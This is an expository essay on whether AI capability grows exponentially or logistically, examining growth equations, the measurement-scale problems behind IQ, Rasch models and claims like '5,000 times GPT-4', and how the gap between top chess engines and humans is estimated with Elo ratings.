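# Logistic or exponential growth of intelligence, and how to measure the gap between humans and a superintelligence

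## The question and the growth curves it compares

Researchers disagree about how capable artificial intelligence (AI) will become. Some expect it to far surpass the best humans, and they describe its progress as exponential growth or an "intelligence explosion". Others expect progress to level off at or slightly above the human level, and they argue that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve.

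In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI will soon plateau near human level or whether its rise far beyond that level has begun. They think a plateau near human level is unlikely, at least for large collectives of AI systems working together. In the WIRED article *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) had asked what evidence there is that human intelligence is not already at or just below the maximum.

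### Whether there is a ceiling, how high it is, and how fast AI nears it

People who argue about whether intelligence grows logistically or exponentially tend to conflate three questions: whether intelligence has a ceiling, how far above the human level that ceiling is, and how fast AI approaches it.

Almost no one denies that intelligence has a ceiling. Genewein and colleagues, who expect AI to go well past humans, still hold that physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligent system. But agreeing that a ceiling exists doesn't settle its height, which could be one per cent above the best human or a million times higher.

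Knowing that growth has a ceiling also doesn't tell us when it will slow. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this point about the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids (S-shaped curves), which it accepts as true. An epidemic must slow down when it runs out of people to infect, but an observer in the third week who knows only that can't tell whether the slowdown is days or months away. She also needs to know how quickly the disease spreads, how quickly patients recover and how many people are still susceptible. The post describes United Nations demographers who repeatedly predicted too early that falling birth rates would level off, and energy analysts who made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. Because these examples were selected for being premature, they don't show how often such predictions are right. The post also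 includes a case where growth did stop. The airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since engineers reached the limits of the last generation of engines and nobody would pay for the next.

The height of the ceiling also doesn't determine how fast AI approaches it. AI could rise slowly towards a very high ceiling over centuries, or reach a low one within a few years and stay there.

### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

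Let *A* be the level of AI ability, *t* be time, and d*A*/d*t* be the rate at which *A* is rising. *A* is hard to measure, and the shape of its curve depends on the scale one picks. For now, we assume that someone has picked a scale.

**Exponential growth** follows the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*

In exponential growth, a quantity *A* grows at a speed proportional to its current level. The constant *k* is the growth rate, the fraction by which *A* grows per unit of time. The doubling time is constant at about 0.69/*k*, so if *A* takes a year to go from 1 to 2, it also takes a year to go from 1,000 to 2,000.

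Effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, has grown roughly exponentially. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to 10. Tenfold growth a year means a *k* of about 2.3 per year and a doubling time of under four months. But effective compute is an input, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the resulting abilities also grow exponentially, only linearly, or somewhere in between.

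**Logistic growth** adds a brake:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*)

Here *K* is the ceiling, and the bracket is the fraction of the ceiling still unused. When *A* is one per cent of *K*, the bracket equals 0.99 and growth is almost exactly exponential, with rate *k*. As *A* rises, the factor *A* speeds growth up while the bracket slows it down. Growth is fastest at *A* = *K*/2, the inflection point. After that, *A* rises by less each year and approaches *K* without reaching it. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised the equation in the 1830s to describe populations that run short of food and space.

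A logistic curve is symmetrical, so its slowdown mirrors its take-off. Real processes that level off may not be symmetrical, and "S-curve" in the AI debate usually means any curve of this general shape.

**Hyperbolic growth** strengthens the feedback instead of braking it:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*p*</sup>, with *p* greater than 1

The exponent *p* measures how strongly the current level of *A* affects its growth rate. With *p* = 2, doubling *A* quadruples its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes five years, the second takes two and a half and the third one and a quarter. The total never exceeds ten years, however many doublings there are, so in the equation *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and futurists borrowed the word. The constant *k* helps set that date. In some models, the world's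 population grew hyperbolically until about 1970.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI systems that improve AI systems, describes growth at the other values of the exponent. At *p* = 0 growth is linear. Between 0 and 1 it is faster than linear but slower than any exponential. At exactly 1 it is exponential, which marks the border between slower growth and runaway growth.

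The table below compares the curves using invented numbers, with each column starting at 1. The exponential doubles every year, the logistic curve has the same *k* and a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbolic curve has *p* = 2 and takes five years to double for the first time.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 100) | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 64 | 39 | 2.5 |
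| 8 | 256 | 72 | 5 |
| 9 | 512 | 84 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | infinite |

In year 3 the exponential and logistic curves are only about six per cent apart, a difference that noisy measurements would hide, although only the logistic curve will level off at 100. The hyperbolic curve looks the least dramatic until shortly before it overtakes the others.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field believes in the actual infinity that the last entry implies. Modellers expect some limit to take over before the hyperbola reaches infinity, so that it, like the exponential, is only the early part of an S-curve. Genewein and colleagues expect the same of finite systems in nature. The modellers claim that growth may stay steep until *A* has risen by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In that case, the hyperbola can describe nearly the whole climb well and still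 be wrong about the end.

Both camps expect growth to follow an S-curve in the long run. The question "logistic or exponential?" is therefore mostly about whether the ceiling, *K*, is close to the human level or so far above it that it doesn't noticeably slow growth for a long time. The growth law still affects how long people would have to wait.

### The logistic curve as a test-taker's chance of success

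There is a second use of the logistic curve in this field, and confusing it with the first produces bad arguments. Statisticians use the curve to link a test-taker's ability to the chance of passing one task. In the simplest version,

*P* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *d*)</sup>)

where *P* is the chance of success, *a* the ability of the test-taker and *d* the difficulty of the task. When ability equals difficulty the chance is 50%. Far below, it is close to zero, and far above, close to 100%. Time appears nowhere in the formula. The "ceiling" of 100% is there because a probability cannot be larger than one.

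If an AI system takes the same test once a year, with every question at difficulty 0, and its ability rises by one unit a year from −3 to 3, its expected scores are 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 per cent. Plotted against time, these scores form an S-curve with an inflection point in the middle, even though ability rose at a constant rate. It would be a mistake to read the last few scores as a sign that AI is levelling off, because the gains shrink only as the scores approach the test's maximum of 100 per cent.

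A saturated test is not evidence that ability has hit a limit or that it is still growing. If the system's ability had stopped for good at 4, it would score about 98% every year from then on. If it had gone on to 6, it would score 99.8%. The scores barely differ because the test has no hard questions left.

A current dispute over data from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, involves both uses of the logistic curve. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis, describes the calculation. The analyst uses the logistic curve in its testing role, fitting it to each model's successes and failures with task length as the measure of difficulty,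 and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, that length is about four minutes.

METR then plots the horizons against the models' release dates and finds exponential growth since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fit an S-curve to METR's data and find that the inflection point has already passed, whereas METR had put it far in the future. They say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast of their own but want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. Their S-curve describes growth because its horizontal axis shows calendar dates; an S-curve plotted against task length, difficulty or ability describes test performance.

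### What counts as a superintelligence

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, from science to social skills and wisdom. His later book *Superintelligence* defines it similarly, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

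Because Bostrom's definition requires breadth, it excludes a chess program that no human can beat but that can do nothing else. In Bostrom's view, the definition also excludes companies and the scientific community. They achieve things no individual could, but they are not intellects, and they do badly at much that a single brain can do easily, such as holding a conversation in real time. The definition doesn't specify what a superintelligence is made of or whether it is conscious. It also gives no unit or threshold for "much smarter", so it places superintelligence above the best humans without specifying how far above them it begins.

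Genewein and colleagues try to define these terms more precisely and set a much higher bar for superintelligence. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system roughly as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence must at least reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Bostrom refused to count large groups of people as superintelligent, whereas this definition uses such a group as the benchmark. A system somewhat better than the best individual in every field would be far above "human level" if that means the median human, but still well short of superintelligence by this definition. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a future system and still disagree about whether AI stalled near the human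 level. Bostrom's comparison with the best individual humans is more widely used, and "superintelligence" has that meaning here unless otherwise stated.

### Good's argument of 1965 and the objections of 2017

The expectation of runaway growth goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people and could design a machine better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quotes him as thinking it more probable than not that people would build such a machine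 within the twentieth century.

As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, the argument relies on repetition: the first machine designs a second, and the second designs a third. This creates a feedback loop in which a higher *A* leads to further growth in *A*, but it does not determine *p* or *K*. Suppose the first redesign raises ability by one unit, the next by half a unit, the next by a quarter, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but the total gain never reaches two units. To get from "better" to "far behind", Good must also assume that the gains do not shrink too fast, and most of the later dispute is about that assumption.

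The best-known objections date from 2017. Kelly, in the WIRED article, rejected the belief that intelligence can expand without limit. Later that year, François Chollet, the creator of the machine learning library Keras, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long associated with the opposite view, responded in December with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply addresses only whether Chollet's arguments are valid and is not presented as a full case for an explosion.

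Kelly and Chollet are often cited together, but they reject different things. Kelly suggests that the limit of intelligence might be at or just above the human level. Chollet mainly questions what the feedback loop can do. In a podcast interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he calls recursive self-improvement real but says that bottlenecks typically keep it from exploding. *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), written five years before the essay, argued that a self-improving AI would stagnate unless its resources kept growing exponentially, though its progress could look exponential at the start. That argument implies a ceiling but does not place it near the human level, so one could accept all of it and still expect a superintelligence.

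Kelly's more basic objection is that intelligence has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning and there is no *A* to put into any of the equations.

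## Why the shape of the curve depends on the scale

Some people who expect superintelligence accept Kelly's premise. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No". It argues that AI could still outclass humans, just as humans outclass chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either. The comparison with chimpanzees only requires observing who does better at nearly everything, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires little more than that.

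To draw a growth curve, we have to give every level of ability a height, which means deciding how large the step is from each level to the next. We would have to decide this even if intelligence had only one dimension, and our choice can make the same progress look exponential or logistic.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual classification of scales comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A 19-member committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had argued for years about whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness, and remained divided. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), Stevens proposed sorting scales by which changes to their numbers leave them just as useful.

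An **ordinal scale** shows only the order of the things it measures. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral. Replacing the numbers 1, 2, 3 with 1, 4, 9 loses no information, because the harder mineral still has the higher number. A relabelling that keeps the order but may change the distances between the numbers is called a monotone transformation.

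An **interval scale** also fixes the relative sizes of differences. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit, so steps that are equal on one scale are equal on the other. The only permitted relabellings have the form *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive. These relabellings can change ratios. The second temperature is twice the first in Celsius but only 1.36 times the first in Fahrenheit.

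A **ratio scale** also has a true zero. The Kelvin scale, for example, starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are about 283 and 293 kelvins, so an object at 20 degrees is 3.5 per cent hotter than one at 10. The only change a ratio scale allows is multiplying every value by a constant, as in converting feet to metres.

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal but said they are meant to approximate interval scales. He saw no need to define zero intelligence. Like everyday temperatures, people's scores lie far above any true zero and differ comparatively little from each other. Leaving zero undefined is reasonable for comparing people, but a graph of AI progress may begin with programs that can do almost nothing and end with a superintelligence.

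Different claims about AI progress require different scales. "This model is better than the last one" requires only a scale that ranks models. "Progress is speeding up" compares the sizes of two gains, so it requires an interval scale. "AI is twice as capable as last year" requires a ratio scale, as does any doubling time. Suppose a capability score goes 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years. Adding 10 to each value, which an interval scale allows, gives 11, 12, 14, 18. The yearly gains still double, but the score no longer does.

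### One history on four scales

Suppose that the ability *x* of the best AI system rises by 1 a year, from −3 in year 0 to 3 in year 6. If *x* is only ordinal, any monotone transformation of it measures ability equally well, and three such transformations produce the three growth laws.

Let *y* = e<sup>*x*</sup>. Because *x* rises by 1 a year, the chain rule gives

d*y*/d*t* = e<sup>*x*</sup> = *y*

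which is exponential growth with a growth rate of 1 and a doubling time of about eight months.

Let *z* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). Its rate of change is e<sup>−*x*</sup>/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)<sup>2</sup>. Since 1 − *z* equals e<sup>−*x*</sup>/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), this is

d*z*/d*t* = *z*(1 − *z*)

which is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point in year 3.

Finally, let *w* = 1/(4 − *x*), which keeps the order as long as *x* is below 4. Then

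d*w*/d*t* = 1/(4 − *x*)<sup>2</sup> = *w*<sup>2</sup>

which is hyperbolic growth with *p* = 2.

| Year | *x* (linear) | *y* (exponential) | *z* (logistic) | *w* (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
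| 7 | 4 | 55 | 0.98 | infinite |

In year 7, the machine's ability rises from 3 to 4 at the same pace as before, but the formula for *w* divides by zero.

*x* seems like the real ability, and the other columns like distortions of it, only because the example began with *x*. A researcher examining the machines would know which tasks each one can do, and that knowledge fits all four columns. If the example had begun with *y*, the steady rise of *x* = ln *y* would look like the distortion.

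Some facts are the same in every column. The order of the machines doesn't change, and neither does the date on which AI first passes a given task, because changing the scale converts the task's difficulty and the machine's ability in the same way. A task of difficulty 1 on the *x* scale has difficulty 2.7 on the *y* scale, and the machine reaches that level in year 4 on both. Whether a system has attained the best possible performance, such as perfect play at noughts and crosses, is also the same on every scale.

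Acceleration, the inflection point, the doubling time and the meaning of "twice as smart" all change from column to column. Even whether growth has a bound can change. If the history goes on forever, *x* rises without limit while *z* never reaches 1. So if minds can always improve a little further, one can choose a scale with or without a ceiling. A ceiling is independent of the scale only if some mind could reach it. People who disagree about how high the ceiling is would therefore do better to say which problems the best possible mind could solve that humans can't.

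*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends tracking progress by following milestones directly instead of merging them into one number, and by comparing sample outputs of old and new models side by side. Relabelling the scale doesn't change the dates of milestones, but we can't tell from those dates whether progress is accelerating unless we also know that the milestones are equally far apart.

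### What an IQ number means

The intelligence quotient began as an actual quotient. According to *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children*, the German psychologist William Stern proposed in 1912 to divide a child's mental age by the child's real age, and the Stanford-Binet test of 1916 expressed the result as a percentage. An eight-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 150, which did mean "1.5 times", but only as a ratio of ages.

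Modern tests dropped the quotient. The tester compares a person with a sample of people of the same age, works out what share of them the person outscores, and finds the point on a normal (bell-shaped) curve that has this share of the population below it. If that point lies *z* standard deviations above the mean, then

IQ = 100 + 15*z*

An IQ score expresses a person's rank. Someone who outscores all but about one person in 2,300 is 3.33 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of 150 on tests that use 15 points per standard deviation and 180 on tests that use 24. If ratios of IQ scores were ratios of intelligence, she would be 1.5 times as intelligent as the average person on one test and 1.8 times on the other. The bell curve is a convention too, so the formula also sets the sizes of the differences between scores.

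An IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the mean. The formula would give that score to the best performer in a population whose size is a number with about 94,600 digits. Among the roughly eight billion people alive, the highest score it can give is about 195. A machine that outperformed all of them would rank first, but its rank wouldn't show how much better it was. A score of 10,000 requires another rule, such as one for converting computing power into IQ points, and the figure then depends entirely on that rule.

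Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, identified the same problem in research on memory training. Several teams had reported, based on higher test scores, that short training courses increased people's intelligence. Haier objected that test scores are not units like inches or grams. A person with an IQ of 130 is in the top two per cent of the population but is not 30 per cent smarter than a person with an IQ of 100, and a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. Haier argued that researchers would need a ratio scale of intelligence, which does not exist, to show convincingly that intelligence has increased.

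Haier calls IQ an interval scale, which is hard to reconcile with the second example, because a three-point difference on such a scale means the same amount everywhere. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* is more consistent and says that IQ scores are "at best" ordinal.

Haier suggests measuring intelligence through quantifiable properties of the brain or of information processing, including response times in milliseconds, which the psychologist Arthur Jensen had championed. Milliseconds form a ratio scale, so someone who responds in half the time is twice as fast. But this scale measures speed, and turning it into a scale of intelligence would require knowing how much more intelligence a halved response time represents. For example, an AI model running on a faster chip gives the same answers sooner.

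### Whether ability is a quantity at all

Haier hopes that better measures will supply the missing scale. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, asks whether there is any quantity to measure. Length is a quantity because lengths add up. If one rod is longer than another, some third length exactly equals the difference, which is why one rod can be three times as long as another. Levels of an attribute can have an order without adding up in this way.

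According to Michell, psychometrics, the science of mental testing, assumes that abilities are quantities without seriously testing the assumption. Psychological theories can sometimes explain why one test question is harder than another, but not what would make a question require exactly double the ability. Michell partly blames Stevens, whose paper defined measurement as assigning numerals according to rules. Under that definition, anyone who scores a test has measured something, so the question of whether abilities are quantities never comes up. Michell also thinks psychologists stood to gain prestige and research money by looking quantitative.

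The makers of a popular commercial school test still claim equal intervals for some of its scores. *Evaluation of the Wechsler Individual Achievement Test-Fourth Edition as a Measurement Instrument* examined the test's manual and found too little evidence there for the claim.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, replied to an earlier version of Michell's charge. They concede much of it for the older practice of adding up correct answers. But they defend item response models, which infer each person's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The simplest is the Rasch model of 1960, which is the formula given earlier for a test-taker's chance of success. One can rewrite it as

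ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* − *d*

where *P*/(1 − *P*) is the odds of a correct answer, *a* the person's ability and *d* the question's difficulty. One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, on every question. Suppose that Ann is one unit above Ben. If Ben has an 80 per cent chance on an easy question, Ann has 92 per cent. If Ben has 20 per cent on a hard one, Ann has 40. The unit means the same thing at both ends of the test, which no IQ point does.

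Borsboom and Mellenbergh also connect the Rasch model to conjoint measurement, the theory that Michell himself had recommended. Conjoint measurement uses only the order of results to test whether two factors, here ability and difficulty, could combine by addition or subtraction. If they do, the results must follow certain rules, which researchers can check. For example, suppose a third person, Carl, joins Ann and Ben, and there are three questions, 1, 2 and 3. If Ann does at least as well on question 2 as Ben does on question 1, and Ben does at least as well on question 3 as Carl does on question 2, then Ann must do at least as well on question 3 as Carl does on question 1. This rule is called double cancellation, because when each comparison is written as ability minus difficulty and the first two are added, Ben and question 2 cancel out. If people's true success rates break the rule, no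 assignment of numbers can make ability and difficulty combine additively.

The reply shows that item response models can fail, and Borsboom and Mellenbergh report that researchers regularly reject them for fitting the data badly. But testing a model doesn't isolate the assumption that ability is a quantity, because it also tests whether the questions depend on a single ability and whether the logistic formula is right. A failure could come from any of these. Borsboom and Mellenbergh accept this and say that all sciences test several hypotheses at once. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell answered that he had accused psychometricians, not their models, and that Borsboom and Mellenbergh had misread the philosophy of science they relied on.

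His more damaging points are about how much a good fit proves. Test-makers commonly discard questions that fit badly, and by discarding enough of them, they can make a test fit almost any model. He also argues that removing error, which makes measurement more precise in most sciences, would eliminate the Rasch model's unit. The model gets that unit from how gradually the chance of success rises with ability. If testers could remove every distraction and lucky guess, each person would pass all questions up to a certain difficulty and fail all harder ones, and the results would only rank people and questions.

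For the dispute about growth curves, a piece of algebra in Michell's paper matters most. If one replaces every ability and difficulty in the Rasch model with its exponential, the formula becomes

*P* = *r*/(1 + *r*), with *r* = e<sup>*a*</sup>/e<sup>*d*</sup>

and the chance of success depends on a ratio instead of a difference. Both versions predict exactly the same answers to every question. But *a* and e<sup>*a*</sup> are the columns *x* and *y* in the table above, so a perfectly fitting Rasch model would still leave a researcher free to describe the same progress as linear or as exponential. She could say that the odds of a correct answer double every year, since odds have a true zero. Whether intelligence doubles when the odds do is a separate matter.

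Michell later suggested, in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, that different degrees of an ability might differ in kind. What improves the ability at one level might then do nothing at another, and the levels would have no common unit. Rasch modellers still disagree, and *Causal Rasch models* compares measuring reading ability with measuring body temperature. *What are we really measuring?* concludes that psychologists have mostly ignored Michell's critique, not refuted it. That gives too little credit to Borsboom and Mellenbergh, who showed that the models make testable predictions, but nobody in this exchange has produced a ratio scale of intelligence.

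### "5,000 times more capable than GPT-4"

Researchers still publish ratio claims about AI. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extrapolate in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that by 2030 AI will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5.

According to their supplement, they took METR's time horizons for a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 50 and divided each model's horizon by GPT-4's. They then fitted an exponential to the ratios for ten of OpenAI's GPT models, released between February 2019 and November 2025, and extended it to the end of 2030. The doubling time was about seven months.

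The 5,000 is a meaningful ratio because it compares task lengths, and task length has a true zero. If GPT-4 could manage tasks of one minute, the AI of 2030 would manage tasks of 5,000 minutes, or about two working weeks. An extrapolation five years beyond the data is open to doubt, but we can check it in 2030. O'Neill and colleagues caution that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks.

The caution leaves out the step from "5,000 times longer" to "5,000 times more capable", which is valid only if capability is proportional to task length. That proportionality is assumed without argument. Someone else could count doublings of task length and report that AI will have gained a little over 12 since GPT-4. On that scale "times as capable" has no meaning, because the zero depends on the unit of time. A one-minute task is at zero if doublings are counted from a minute, and at almost six if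 they are counted from a second.

In the same paper's box on the definition of AI, O'Neill and colleagues cite a framework that scores systems across ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 gets 27 per cent and GPT-5 gets 57 per cent. By those scores GPT-5 is about twice as capable as GPT-4, but by the task-length figures it is 25 times as capable (5,000 divided by 200). Because the framework stops at 100 per cent, no future system could score more than 3.7 times as high as GPT-4.

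### The missing y-axis

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this difficulty affects every current measure of AI. Saying that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" requires a vertical axis on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of heating. Lewis holds that no such axis exists for AI capability. Test scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many tests into one number) and METR's time horizons all measure something related to capability, but each may stretch some parts of the range and squeeze others.

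Running speed can be measured on a ratio scale, and faster footballers tend to be better, but nobody would say that a player who runs 5 per cent faster is 5 per cent better at football. Even an ideal Rasch scale for AI would have the same defect, because it would measure how well a system answers test questions, and the people who argue about superintelligence care about more than that.

Lewis thinks the size of a gap can be meaningful. People can often rank gaps by size even when they can't put a number on them. Most would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the one between the United States and Iceland. Similarly, few would accept a scale on which a minor update to an AI model is a bigger advance than everything before it. Such judgements rule out the most extreme relabellings of the scale. They help less in telling linear from exponential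 growth, because that requires comparing gaps at very different levels, where people's intuitions are weakest.

Temperature once had a similar problem, and physicists solved it. People could tell hotter from colder long before they could say by how much. Early thermometers relied on the expansion of a liquid, and since mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, their scales disagreed between the fixed points. Thermodynamics provided a definition that doesn't depend on any liquid. An ideal heat engine takes in heat from a hot body and gives off some of it to a cold one, and the ratio of these two amounts depends only on the two temperatures. Physicists therefore defined the ratio of the temperatures as the ratio of the heats, which gave a ratio scale with a true zero. Lewis hopes that a theory of intelligence might provide a similar scale, perhaps starting from the fairly regular laws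 that relate an AI model's training computation to its errors in predicting text.

But AI researchers start from a worse position than thermometer-makers did. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave slightly different readings, while different measures of AI produce differently shaped curves. Thermometer-makers could all use the freezing and boiling points of water as fixed points, and AI has few equivalents. Test writers also aim AI tests at what current and soon-expected models can nearly do, so the tests change along with the models. Until there is a theory, Lewis would rather split the general question into specific ones with their own units, such as how many security incidents AI causes or how much people will pay for a better model.

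## Chess and Go, where a superhuman gap has been measured

Machines overtook the best chess players around the turn of the century and the best Go players in 2016, so people have had years to measure the gap. Skill at a board game is also easier to measure than general ability, because being good at chess is almost the same as winning at chess, and wins are easy to count.

### Elo ratings and winning odds

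The Hungarian-American physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess federations use. If player A has the rating *R*<sub>a</sub> and player B the rating *R*<sub>b</sub>, A's expected score per game is

*E* = 1/(1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>b</sub> − *R*<sub>a</sub>)/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Players who score more than *E* gain rating points, and players who score less lose them.

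With equal ratings, *E* is 0.5. A lead of 400 rating points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.909, so A is expected to score ten points for every one B scores. A lead of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.990, a ratio of 100 to 1. Every further 400 rating points multiply the odds by ten, and about 120 double them.

This is the logistic curve in its testing role again, with an opponent in place of a test question. As with the Rasch model, one can rewrite it in terms of ratios. Give each player a strength *s* = 10<sup>*R*/400</sup>, and the formula becomes

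*E* = *s*<sub>a</sub>/(*s*<sub>a</sub> + *s*<sub>b</sub>)

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. Elo ratings have no true zero, because adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating leaves every prediction unchanged. In the Bradley-Terry model, a player of strength zero would lose every game, and doubling a player's strength doubles her odds against every opponent, so winning odds form a ratio scale. The model is also testable. If it holds, and A scores 10 to 1 against B while B scores 10 to 1 against C, then A must score 100 to 1 against C.

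But 100 times the odds doesn't mean 100 times better at chess. The odds depend on the format. If A beats B in ten games out of eleven, with no draws, A's odds of winning a single game are 10 to 1. In a best-of-three match they rise to about 42 to 1, though neither player has improved. The odds also depend heavily on reliability. Suppose two machines find equally good ideas, but one loses one game in 100 by blundering and the other loses one in 1,000. Against opponents who can win only when the machine blunders, the second machine has about ten times the odds of the first. Avoiding blunders is a large part of chess, but few people would call the second machine ten times better.

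### The best human and the best engines

The international chess federation, FIDE, rates people on their games against other people. Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026), a Bulgarian news report on the December ratings, ranks Magnus Carlsen first with 2804 points, followed by Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura with 2792 each.

Chess programs, or engines, are rated on separate lists. A copy of the May 2026 blitz list from CCRL (2026), a group of volunteer testers, shows the open-source engine Stockfish 17.1 in first place, with a rating of 3792. (In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game.) Subtracting Carlsen's rating gives a gap of 988 points, which corresponds to odds of nearly 300 to 1.

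Subtracting Carlsen's rating from Stockfish's is dubious because the two ratings come from lists that don't share a zero. Ratings measure only the differences between players in the same pool, and the engines on CCRL's lists play other engines. Even two engine lists can disagree. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on a list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, and at 3829 on a list with a different set of shuffled positions. Switching between these figures changes the implied odds against Carlsen by a factor of more than four. Banks strongly advises readers to look at many lists.

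Games between people and engines could link the human and engine rating pools, but ordinary games now provide little information about the size of the gap. A human should draw about one game in 90 if the true gap is 900 points, and one in 50,000 if it is 2,000, so a 20-game match would probably end 20–0 in either case. Engines are clearly stronger, and Stockfish's developers say that theirs beats any human even on old hardware, but the size of the gap is uncertain by hundreds of points.

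### Draws and the rating of perfect play

Chess has a finite number of positions and its rules prevent endless games, so with perfect play every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. No computer can work out which the starting position is, but most experts believe it is a draw. If they are right, a perfect player cannot beat an opponent who makes no losing mistake, which limits how far its rating can rise above that opponent's.

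The best engines make few losing mistakes. On CCRL's blitz list, Stockfish 17.1 drew 75 per cent of its games, and Reckless, rated 26 points lower, drew 90 per cent. Testers therefore often start engine games from openings that leave one side in trouble. Pohl's rating list in *SPCC* uses such openings and also counts game pairs, in which two engines play the same opening twice with colours reversed. A stronger engine can then win with the good side and draw with the bad one.

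The size of the gap also depends on how much a draw counts. In *Diary STC rating list*, Schröder tested a January 2026 version of Stockfish in 27,000 games against other strong engines. It won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. Its score was 64 per cent, which is a lead of 100 points by Elo's formula. Excluding draws, it won 87 per cent of its games, which is a lead of 327 points. The formula doesn't determine which number better describes the gap in skill.

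Several people have nevertheless estimated the rating of perfect play. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in his University at Buffalo seminar notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), calls a strategy "top-class" if it would score at least 25 per cent against every possible opponent, for example by drawing half the games and losing the rest. He finds it plausible that the best engines meet this standard if they have enough time and vary their moves a little, so that no opponent can prepare a trap. A score of 25 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1 against, corresponds to a rating gap of about 190 points. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, nobody can be rated more than about 200 points above it, which puts the ceiling in the 3800s. Regan treats 3500 to 4000 as the reasonable range.

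The result depends on the 25 per cent figure, which is a judgement. In a forum discussion nine years earlier, *Estimated Elo Perfect Play* (Regan, Laskos and others, 2016), Regan claimed only 10 per cent for the engines of the time, which leaves room for almost 400 points of improvement.

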